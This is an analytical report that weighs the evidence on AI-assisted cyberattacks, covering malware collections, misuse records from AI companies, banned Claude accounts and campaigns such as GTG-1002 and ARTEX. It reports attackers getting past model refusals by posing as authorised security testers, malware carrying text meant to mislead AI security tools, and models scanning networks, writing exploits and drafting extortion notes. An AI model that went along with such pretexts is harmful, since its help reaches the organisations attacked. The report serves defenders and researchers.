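Even the 12 files had fairly weak links to AI. Eight were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several research teams believe was written partly with a language model. (Unit 42's text mentions seven versions, but its table lists eight, and only eight brings the total to 12.) The other four were a recipe app with a hidden backdoor, a fake Dropbox installer, a password stealer delivered through an AI-enabled infection chain, and a file that Unit 42 included because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-branded bait. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running.

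The number of files also differs greatly from the number of attempted attacks. The recipe app alone reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts.

Unit 42 published the 3% figure in August 2026, but the records it used from customers' computers run only from December 2024 to June 2025, before the release of the coding agents that easily solved RAND's hacking challenges. If the collection includes files that first appeared after June 2025, the search could not have found them, and the 3% figure would be too low.

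The search method may have lowered it further. Unit 42 identified each file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes, so the search could find only exact copies. If an attacker had a model rewrite a program before each attack, the search would miss the rewritten copies. Such rewriting might be one of the main ways malware authors use AI.

The 3% figure also lacks a baseline. Researchers and testers upload ordinary malware to VirusTotal too, and if 405 ordinary files turned up on customers' computers just as rarely, the low rate would have nothing to do with AI. The perfect detection record is no more informative, because Unit 42 started from files that someone had already recognised as suspicious, and no company can count the malware its products missed.

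### Traces of AI in 22,331 files

Arctic Wolf looked for signs of AI in large repositories of malware. Its researchers wrote YARA rules, which are search patterns that analysts use to sort files, to find traces such as tutorial-style comments, numbered steps, emoji, citation markers left over from a chatbot's web search, and stored keys to AI services. From February 2025 to February 2026, 22,331 files matched.

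Signature-based antivirus programs, which look for patterns known from earlier malware, detected nothing in 39% of the files (about 8,700) when Arctic Wolf collected them. The company could link only 1.4% of all the files (about 313) to known attackers or targeted attacks. It concluded that AI had mainly increased the number of people who can build working malware.

Rules of this kind find only authors who leave traces. An author can easily delete a model's comments, and compiling the program removes them anyway. The collection therefore leans towards careless authors, which may partly explain why so few of the files belonged to known groups. AI also makes different groups' code look more alike, so the other 98.6% may include some skilled work that went unrecognised.

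Arctic Wolf's rules may also flag files that no model wrote. A rule for emoji in batch files (simple scripts of Windows commands) accounted for 30% of the matches, and a more general emoji rule for another 9%, but people put emoji in scripts before ChatGPT. The rules for connections and keys to AI services could match a hobbyist's harmless chatbot that someone had uploaded for a scan. Arctic Wolf gives no false-positive rate, so readers cannot correct for such mistakes.

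Antivirus programs would find nothing in a harmless file and might ignore a broken one, so the 39% is weaker evidence than Arctic Wolf suggests that much of this malware is new in structure or built to evade detection. Some of the flagged scripts were certainly broken. They tried to load Mimikatz, a Windows program for stealing passwords, as if it were a component of the Python programming language, and crashed before doing anything malicious. If 30 of every 100 flagged files were harmless or broken and antivirus programs rightly ignored them, only 9 of the other 70, or 13%, would have escaped detection. The 39% also needs a baseline, because new malware often escapes signatures at first even when a person wrote it.

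The number of matches jumped from 155 in February 2025 to 1,441 in March. Arctic Wolf links the jump to DeepSeek R1, a cheap Chinese model released on 20 January, but its counts don't cover any month before the release. Monthly matches then levelled off, averaging about 1,870 from March to August and about 1,850 from September to January, although models improved greatly in that time. Malware authors may have already adopted AI by the spring of 2025, or newer models and more experienced users may have left fewer of the traces the rules detect.

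Some of the files were clearly in use. Several password stealers sent stolen data to chat accounts that were still active when Arctic Wolf found them. The developers of one family, NyxStealer, had taken it through six generations and sold it as a service. But Arctic Wolf did not measure how many of the 22,331 files reached a victim, so its study and Unit 42's can both be right. Many people were trying to write malware with AI, but through mid-2025 few of the results that researchers could recognise had turned up on the computers of one large security company's customers.

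### A new file and a new technique

A language model can write the same malicious program many times, with different names, structure and wording each time. *Vibe Coded Malware* explains that these versions lack the shared fragments found in malware built from a common toolkit. The number of distinct malware files can therefore grow without any new technique.

Signature detection is weak against new files because it compares each file with those analysts have already seen. Behavioural detection monitors what a program does when it runs. Ransomware has to alter many files quickly, and it usually tries to destroy backups too. If an attacker makes 1,000 versions of one ransomware program, a signature based on the hash of one version catches only that version, while a rule triggered by the destruction of backups can catch them all. Attackers were using automatic tools to disguise their files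 long before language models, which is partly why security companies developed behavioural detection.

Versions of the FunkSec ransomware turned off Windows' antivirus, deleted its backup copies, and replaced the desktop background with a ransom note. Ransomware had done all of this for years, and Unit 42's products raised an alert for every version that ran. Unit 42 takes the number of versions, all compiled within six days in January 2025, as a sign that AI sped up the work. This is weak evidence, since a programmer can rename a project and recompile it in under a minute.

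FunkSec, a ransomware group, openly acknowledged using AI for parts of its code, according to CSIS. CSIS also reports that FunkSec's ransomware and another family, RALord, share encryption flaws that come from templates written by WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. FunkSec may have needed AI to produce ransomware at all, but a newcomer could also have started from Conti's leaked source code, as the Gunra group appears to have done.

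State-backed groups also use AI to change how files look. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes two malware families that hackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of AI-written filler meant to make them look like routine administrative software. LONGSTREAM contains 32 separate checks for whether daylight saving time is in force. In CANFAIL, the attackers left in the model's comments pointing out which blocks of code served no purpose. Filler can mislead a scanner or an analyst who reads the code, but it doesn't change what the malicious code does when it runs.

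Behavioural detection keeps this advantage only while attackers behave the same way, and only where it is installed and set to block what it detects. The antivirus program at the Irish health service detected the attacker's tools but could not block them because it was in monitoring mode. Many servers and routers run no such software. An attacker with a new technique could also evade rules written for old ones, so the more worrying question is whether AI helps attackers behave differently.

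### Malware that asks a model what to do

Malware that calls AI while running could in principle adapt to whatever it finds on a computer. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) listed five malware families with novel uses of AI, and researchers have described others since.

| Family | What it uses AI for | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Carries text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Used in attacks |
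| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Google's model Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus programs miss it | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Has a model write the scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Proof of concept |
| LAMEHUG, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL | Asks a model for commands that collect documents and system details | Used in attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for passwords and keys | Used in attacks |
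| HONESTCUE | Asks Gemini to write the code for its second stage | Not linked to any campaign |
| PROMPTSPY | Asks Gemini where to tap on an Android phone's screen | Google found no copies in its app store |

LAMEHUG was the first malware that Google saw calling a language model in a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine in 2025. The malware posed as an image generator. While the victim was making pictures, it sent prewritten requests to an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ran the commands the model returned, and sent the results to the attackers.

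LAMEHUG's requests to the model never changed, so APT28 could have written the commands into the program once and got much the same result. Leaving the commands out gives a signature scanner less to recognise, but it also makes the malware depend on an outside service. LAMEHUG probably used stolen access tokens, which the service's provider can cancel. According to CSIS, CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness or sophistication.

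PROMPTFLUX was more ambitious but less finished. One version was supposed to have Gemini rewrite its entire code every hour, but the author had disabled the self-updating function in the samples that Google Threat Intelligence Group examined, and the program could not yet break into anything. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that the developer of HONESTCUE was probably one person or a small group testing ideas. About 8% of the files in Arctic Wolf's collection contained code for calling a model while running, mostly for simple jobs such as choosing names or writing messages.

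PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET discovered, comes closest to real adaptation. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with the place to tap or swipe. This would be hard to program in advance because menus differ between phones, and a fixed script would often press the wrong spot. The first known use was only to keep the malicious app pinned in the list of recent apps, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the attackers can give the program other goals without rewriting it. Nobody has published figures on how many phones it infected.

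A model can direct an intrusion from the attacker's own computers, so the malware does not need to contain requests to it. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that by November 2026 one such framework was exploiting patched flaws without human input. If this becomes the usual method, malware collections will miss much of what AI contributes, because the files on the victim's computer may be ordinary.

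### VoidLink, a test of skilled use

Most of the malware described so far was crude, experimental or no better for having used AI. The main exception is VoidLink, a set of programs for controlling hacked Linux computers, especially those in cloud data centres. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (13 January 2026) describes 37 add-ons for tasks such as stealing passwords and spreading through a network. VoidLink checks which security products a computer runs, estimates the risk of discovery and adjusts its behaviour, for example by scanning a network more slowly. It also includes several rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's files and activity) and picks the one that suits the computer.

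VoidLink ranks high on stealth and adaptability, the usual marks of sophistication. Some of it also seems to be new. Sysdig, a cloud security company, calls VoidLink the first documented case of a control server that builds a rootkit on demand for each victim's version of Linux. Check Point Research at first thought its developers were highly expert and saw signs of a well-organised team.

A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) attributed almost all of the malware's code to AI, probably under the direction of one person. An unprotected folder on the developer's server held files that TRAE, an AI coding program, creates automatically, and these contained parts of the instructions to the model. The researchers also found detailed work plans in Chinese for three teams that apparently never existed. The source code followed the plans' style rules almost exactly, and when the researchers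 gave the plans to a model in TRAE, it produced similar code. A test report dated 4 December 2025, one week after the earliest plan, recorded a working program of more than 88,000 lines, and someone had uploaded a compiled version to VirusTotal by about then.

The last test shows only that AI could have written VoidLink, and a developer can fake dates, but together the leaked files are strong evidence that it did. Source code for the rootkits, from a separate leak, supports this. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* found that the code contained numbered rounds of fixes, comments explaining the obvious, and notes that read like a model comparing alternatives. It also found signs of human work, including ten successive attempts at one hiding method and versions compiled for particular systems. Elastic concluded that a person set the requirements and tested the results while a model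 wrote and corrected the code. Downing's *VoidLink* found similar labels and debugging messages in the finished program.

How much time AI saved is less certain. Check Point Research contrasts a plan for 30 weeks of work with the less than one week it took to produce a working version of VoidLink. But a model wrote the plan, so the 30 weeks don't measure how long people would have needed, and the developer gave the model some existing code to start from. Cisco Talos, the research team of the network company Cisco, found victims dating back to September 2025, two months before the earliest plan. Talos thinks these victims had an earlier version and that the leaked plans describe version 2.0. If so, that week produced a new version of a program that already worked. Talos still believes that a small team would have struggled to build VoidLink in about two months without AI.

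VoidLink's use in crime or espionage is also unproven. It logs each operator's actions and can limit some users to viewing, features that suit a company hired to test its clients' security. Cisco Talos could not rule out that the intrusions were tests of this kind. The operators did not appear to use AI during the intrusions themselves.

Researchers disagree about whether the case shows AI replacing skill or multiplying it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) attributes the result to deep security knowledge and disciplined planning, and contrasts the developer with forum members who ask a chatbot for malware as if they were using a search engine. Elastic Security Labs thinks that someone with moderate knowledge of Linux could now build such rootkits by working with a model. Neither team has independent evidence of how skilled the developer was.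 Check Point originally estimated this from the quality of the code, which became much weaker evidence once it turned out that a model had written it. The careful testing suggests that the developer knew what the program had to do, but knowing that requires less expertise than writing the program.

VoidLink, which CSIS calls an outlier, is rare among the cases researchers have uncovered, but they learned how it was made only because its developer left a folder open. Check Point had already studied the program closely and taken it for the work of a skilled team. If other capable developers work the same way but protect their files, their malware will look like good human work and will not appear in any count of AI malware.

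## Misuse records kept by AI companies

The company that runs a model can learn how an attacker used it, because every instruction passes through the company's computers. AI companies search records of these instructions for misuse, ban the accounts responsible and publish some of what they find. The records are good evidence of what attackers ask AI to do, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks take place or how well they work.

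### What a provider can see

A provider can read an attacker's requests and the model's replies. It sees more when the attacker uses a coding agent, because the agent also sends the model the output of the commands it runs. That output can include the names of targets and signs of whether a command worked.

An AI provider can't tell from a request alone who is asking or why. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described hackers who told Gemini that they were security experts auditing a router's software. Real security experts make the same request, so providers look for other clues. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked a set of ChatGPT accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the account users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups.

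Attackers also use more than one model. WPTV's *Evolution not revolution* reports that Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to adjust a phishing tool that would eventually run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI could see the work on the tool, but not what the tool later did with another company's model. When attackers run an open model on their own hardware, no provider can see how they use it.

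Providers often can't see what users do with the output. Someone who asks for a password stealer and installs it on 500 computers may leave the same record as someone who never uses it.

One account also does not always correspond to one attacker. OpenAI concluded that a single operator was behind the Russian-language accounts, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers using automated systems to register accounts in bulk and switch between them. Several attackers may instead share one stolen account. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes criminals who steal access to paid AI services and resell it, leaving some account owners with more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.

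### The 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from using Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the researchers, who work at the company, kept only those with enough detail to map onto MITRE ATT&CK. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summary to the catalogue's techniques. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 of its tactics. (Verizon used 11 months of the data in its 2026 breach report.)

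Most accounts wanted help with preparation.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Building capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts sought help with lateral movement. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers rely on AI less once they are inside a network and have to adapt to what they find. That may be right, but two other things would produce the same pattern. Many attackers never get into a network, so they have no use for such help. The record of an account also ends when Anthropic bans it, so if the company catches someone writing malware, it will not see what they do with it later.

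The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. The researchers write that five years ago, such breadth might have indicated a well-resourced operation. But a single password stealer that disguises its code, turns off the antivirus program, collects files and sends them to the attacker covers several techniques, so an account can reach a fairly high count by working on one program, without breaking into anything.

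### A score for concern

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up three parts:

risk score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

"Threat" covers the clarity of the user's malicious intent, their technical skill, their efforts to avoid detection and other intelligence about them. "Vulnerability" measures how far the model could help with the requested harm, not flaws in software, with extra points for coding agents and other interfaces that allow automation. "Impact" covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by investigators and Anthropic's automatic classifiers.

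Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, so the risk is zero if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues added them instead because they wanted to catch cases early, such as when a user has built working malware but has no known victim. If such a user got 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact, the total would be 50, above the average of 46.8 for all 832 accounts. The researchers say that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

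It does not measure uplift either, because it includes no comparison with other tools, such as Conti's leaked source code.

### From 33.5% to 56.1%

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers conduct "increasingly sophisticated cyber operations with greater ease". The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error for the 22.6-point difference would be about 7 points if the accounts were split evenly between the two periods.

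The attackers' requests changed much less than the scores. Account discovery, which means finding which user accounts exist on a hacked system, rose by 8.9%, and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%. Capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The researchers call the shift subtle. The most common techniques stayed much the same, and the later stages of an attack remained rare.

A small change in scores can move many accounts across a threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an increase of about 6 points for every account would raise the share of accounts past the threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%.

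Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection at Anthropic may have contributed to that increase. The company's classifiers supply some of the points, and better detection can uncover more evidence against the same kind of user. A shift towards coding agents would also add points, although the researchers found no significant difference in risk between users of different interfaces. Having people grade a sample of accounts from both halves, without knowing the dates, would help separate a change in attackers from a change in measurement.

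The mix of accounts may also have changed. Suppose Anthropic finds 100 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones in the first half. In the second half it finds the same 100 riskier accounts, but 120 of the low-risk users have moved to an open model. The riskier share rises from 33% to 56%, almost the same rise as in the study, even though the number of riskier accounts is unchanged and the total has fallen. A change in the mix could also hide an increase if the most dangerous attackers leave.

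For the same reason, the study is poor evidence for its claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The published figures are shares of a selected group. Counting attackers would require at least the total number of malicious accounts in each half and a way to tell which accounts belonged to the same person.

### Live operations without more skill

The change in requests is better evidence than the change in scores, because it depends less on how Anthropic weighs a case. An attacker looking for accounts on a hacked system has usually broken in already. Guru and colleagues also saw more users with low or moderate skill asking for help during live operations, which had mostly been the work of a small group of high-risk users. The data are therefore evidence of a modest shift from preparation towards live operations, but not of a matching rise in the attackers' own skill.

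If AI replaces skill, it should matter most in live operations, where ready-made kits help little. Requests for lateral movement were the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that made them had an average risk score of 56.4, about 10 points higher than the rest. This is partly because the scoring gives such techniques a high weight.

The researchers also compared technical skill with the rest of the score and found a correlation of only 0.28, which means that skill accounts for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other components. The number of techniques an account used was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. GTG-1002, the Chinese state-backed espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used.

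The weak correlation could arise because AI lets unskilled people do dangerous things, or because skill was poorly measured. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert who delegates everything to an agent may type the same short requests as a beginner. Random grading errors weaken any correlation. If they made up half of the variation in both measures, a true correlation of 0.56 would appear as 0.28.

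The skill grades probably had little effect on the overall scores. When the researchers left them out, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the full ranking hardly changed. The doubts about Claude as a grader therefore apply mainly to the finding that skill matters little, not to the rise in risk.

The study also ends in March 2026, a month before Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network. Most of the 832 users worked with models considerably weaker than today's, and attackers with current models may ask for a different mix of help.

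### Known methods at higher speed

OpenAI reached a more cautious conclusion about attackers' use of its models. Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that the cases it had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", WPTV reported. The Russian-speaking criminals, for example, used ChatGPT to develop and refine remote-control programs and password stealers, both long-established kinds of malware.

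Flossman was speaking about OpenAI's October 2025 report, which came before most of the progress in hacking agents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) still described attackers combining AI with traditional tools, such as websites and social media accounts. The company's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers Russian and Iranian propaganda rather than hacking, so it can't show whether Flossman's conclusion still holds.

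Google has a wider view because it combines Gemini's records with its own research and Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers using AI had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In May it found that attackers mostly used models for research and solving technical problems, as other people do. Some asked for charts of who worked in the finance or security departments of large companies. One tried to identify the exact computer a target used, and asked for photographs of the person using it.

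Productivity gains can still be large. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers who used AI agents to break into a cloud system, then plan, build and run a mass password theft campaign, all in under six hours.

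The new edition of Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, also emphasises speed. It says AI is accelerating discovery, analysis and automation for both attackers and defenders, and shortening the security cycle from days to minutes. According to Geller (2026), in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, Microsoft also reports that AI is automating ransomware attacks. Such automation could mean more attacks, faster attacks or both, and it doesn't require a new method.

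### Two reports of something new

Google has gone further than OpenAI or Microsoft in reporting new abilities. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit let anyone with a valid password skip the second login step in a popular program for managing servers. Several prominent criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google warned the program's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

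The flaw was a logic error in which the program's developer had written an exception that contradicted the rule requiring a second login step. Conventional scanners tend to miss such errors because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. A language model can compare what the code does with what its developer seems to have intended. Google was confident that AI had helped find and exploit the flaw because the script contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity rating. These traces are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

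The case is clearer evidence of a new use of AI than of a new level of skill. Criminals who find their own zero-days would differ from groups like Medusa, which gets its early exploits from others. But people found zero-days long before language models existed, and these criminals might have found theirs without one.

The second report came in November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google named exploit_agent. The system compares widely used software before and after each security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and launches it against computers that have not been updated. Google believes this was the first attack in which AI handled every stage without a human.

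Self-spreading worms have attacked computers without human direction for decades, but people wrote their exploits in advance. Exploit_agent writes new ones as updates appear, which makes it more adaptable. It did worse on stealth because tools of this kind leave conspicuous traces. Some AI-written exploits also don't work. After two flaws in the programming language PHP were fixed on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably written by AI, so counting published exploits would greatly exaggerate the danger.

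Even Google does not think methods have changed much overall. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale", Matthews reported. Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked.

Neither discovery depended on Gemini's records. Google identified the zero-day from the exploit's code and does not believe the criminals used Gemini. It learned of exploit_agent from a server the operator had left exposed. The system split its work between commercial models and models running on the operator's own hardware, so each commercial provider would have seen only part of it. Some requests may have looked like ordinary software maintenance, because developers also ask models to explain what an update changed.

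## Intrusions carried out with AI

Investigators who study a break-in can sometimes establish facts missing from an AI company's records, such as how many organisations the attacker reached and whether the methods were new. In most of the campaigns they have described since mid-2025, AI helped attackers use known methods against more targets or in less time. A browser exploit from August 2026 is the best candidate for a more advanced attack, but the evidence that AI helped build it is incomplete.

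### One extortionist and 17 organisations

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data rather than encrypting the victims' files, and some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

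The criminal used Claude at nearly every stage of the attacks. Claude scanned for weak remote-access systems, helped to steal passwords and spread through networks, and sorted the stolen files. It also suggested ransom amounts based on victims' financial records and wrote the threatening notes. The criminal set the goals and gave Claude standing instructions on which methods to prefer.

Ransomware gangs had long broken in through remote-access systems and threatened to leak data. The tailored threats were more unusual. Carlini and colleagues had predicted such threats earlier that year.

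Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring its service and banned the accounts. It published no count of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate. It is also unclear how skilled the criminal was. Jackson and colleagues describe someone with limited technical skills, while Anthropic stressed that one person had achieved the impact of a whole team, which a skilled person could also have done.

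In a similar case, the operator does seem to have been skilled. CSIS describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 by a single "capable operator" who used Claude Code and ChatGPT. The tools automated reconnaissance across hundreds of servers and sped up work on exploits, but the operator directed every stage. Claude Code at first refused to do the reconnaissance, but within 40 minutes the operator had got round the refusal and started the live attack.

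### GTG-1002 and the 90% claim

Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. The Chinese state-backed group behind it attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a handful of the attacks succeeded. The group later received the maximum score on Anthropic's risk scale.

The group built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks, and told the model it was doing authorised tests for a security company. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and the choice of which data to take. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to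 six critical decisions per intrusion.

Some later descriptions of the campaign omitted the role people played in it. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* concluded that the adversary no longer "needs a human", which goes well beyond what Anthropic reported.

The estimate of 80% to 90% matters because of what it would imply for volume. If AI takes over a share of the labour, the same staff can run more operations:

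operations per person, compared with before = 1 / (1 − AI's share of the labour)

If AI saved 80% of the time people would otherwise have spent working, each person could run five times as many operations, and at 90% ten times as many. But Anthropic inferred AI's share of the work from the pace and volume of activity. An agent that sends thousands of requests, many of them pointless, can carry out 90% of the actions and still save much less than 90% of the time.

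Checking the model's work also took time. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. If an operator needs an hour to check each reported find and one in four is real, each real find requires four hours of human work, however quickly the model produced it. Anthropic considered these false reports an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

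The group relied mainly on freely available hacking tools, so the novelty was in how it organised the work. Its success rate is weak evidence of how much AI helped, because there is no way to know how many of its targets the group would have entered without AI.

Outsiders had little evidence with which to judge the claims. Critics quoted by the University of Melbourne wanted the missing indicators of compromise for defensive reasons, but the indicators would also have let other investigators look for the campaign in victims' records and check Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that other users could not.

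That doubt has become harder to sustain. By the spring of 2026, Claude Code could solve all of RAND's hacking challenges with simple prompts, and Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network. Those results make a largely automated campaign plausible, but they came from newer models, so they can't confirm the figure of 80% to 90%. CSIS accepts the case as "a genuinely significant development" but thinks the Mexican breach, which a person directed throughout, was more typical of the time.

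### Hundreds of firewalls

A campaign that Amazon reported in February 2026 is close to a natural test of whether AI lets a low-skilled attacker reach many victims. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These are Fortinet firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon thought the attacker, who may have been one person or a small group, wanted money and had limited technical ability.

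The attacker got in without needing a software flaw, because the devices had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second login step. The attacker used at least two commercial AI models to write attack plans and code, including programs to extract passwords and network details from the devices' settings. In several organisations the attacker then stole the main password database and targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before they encrypt a network.

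The attacker usually failed against harder targets, noting patched systems and closed connections, and moved on to easier networks. Amazon learned this from the plans, code and notes, which the attacker had left on an unprotected server.

Six hundred devices in 39 days is about 15 a day, which is a lot for someone with little skill. But a simple script can try common passwords on thousands of devices, and criminals were using such scripts long before language models. The total therefore depends largely on how many devices were poorly protected. Some organisations owned several of the devices, so the number of organisations affected was smaller.

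AI probably helped more after the break-in, when the attacker had to make sense of unfamiliar networks. Kits for beginners offer little help at that stage, so the attacker's progress there is some evidence that AI can replace skill. But Amazon described far fewer successes there than at the first login, and the later successes were in weakly defended networks. The attacker's ability seems to have risen from low to average.

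ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes another small group, UAT-10147, which compiled a list of roughly 170,000 web addresses to attack through publicly known flaws, some more than ten years old. The group used AI to write an exploitation guide and four scripts that automated delivering, checking and installing the attack. Jacob Krell, a security expert whom the company quotes, argues that this work once required an experienced operator to troubleshoot each target separately. However, the 170,000 addresses were only targets, and if one attempt in 1,000 worked, the group would have had 170 victims.

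### A hacking agent anyone could download

GTG-1002 had to build its own agentic attack framework, software that lets a language model run hacking tools, read the results and choose the next step. By the summer of 2026 attackers could download one called ARTEX for free. Its developer released it in July for authorised security testing, according to an FBI alert of 13 November reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) gives the release month as August. ARTEX users describe a goal in ordinary language, and a team of AI agents turns it into commands and runs them.

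ARTEX does not include a model, so users connect one of their choice. DeepSeek's Flash models, from China, were the most common on the attackers' systems that investigators examined. The FBI attributes this to the models being cheap and capable and showing no visible resistance to requests that users presented as security testing. An American AI company could therefore have banned every malicious account it found without stopping most of this activity.

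The FBI said that criminals and state-backed groups used ARTEX against organisations in at least ten sectors, including finance, defence and healthcare. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. In another attack, on customers of a backup service run by ConnectWise, attackers tried to log in to more than 2,250 of the customers' systems. The alert does not give the number of successful logins.

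The developer withdrew ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of misuse, but other people had already copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), citing The Hacker News, reports that internet scans between June and 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. The FBI's figure for early November was lower, at over 1,600, perhaps because it covered only the panels online at one time.

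Neither figure measures the number of attackers, because researchers and professional testers also run ARTEX, one attacker can run several panels, and the scans miss any panel behind a firewall. The figures do show that removing the original had little effect on supply.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre described the same wave on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It named ARTEX as the main framework and listed five others. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that the frameworks tried one weakness after another in victims' internet-facing systems. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attacker a foothold that an AI agent or a person could use later.

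The agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that a typical attacker could already get the agents' tools, Martin reports. It also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". These statements are consistent if the uplift comes from how the agents use the tools. An agent searches more thoroughly than a person, corrects its failed attempts at once and costs little to run, so it can find a forgotten password or an unprotected service that a human attacker would miss.

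The FBI went further, stating that people with minimal expertise could now run "sophisticated campaigns". Whether that is right depends on what counts as sophistication. The attacks showed little novelty, since they used known weaknesses, and little stealth, since both agencies called them noisy. They were stronger on adaptability. The FBI's follow-up notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, lists rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords among the typical signs of such attacks.

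A noisy intrusion gives defenders a chance only if they can respond in time. The FBI found that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In the Irish health service, the attacker first used administrator accounts 50 days after someone opened the infected file. A security team that takes four hours to act on an alert would have stopped the Irish attacker easily, but would act an hour too late against the fastest ARTEX intrusions, even with an alert in the first minute. The NCSC warns that later frameworks may be quieter.

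### The attack on the European Commission

One of the best-known victims was the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November. Its spokesman called it an "AI-generated cybercampaign" but did not name the tool. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, writes that the news outlet POLITICO reported that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified the tool as ARTEX.

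The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. The Commission caused part of the disruption itself by taking several applications offline as a precaution. Cameron (2026), in *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*, reported that most of them were working again by the time of the announcement. Investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly, though the Commission notified some affected individuals. It knew of no ransom demand.

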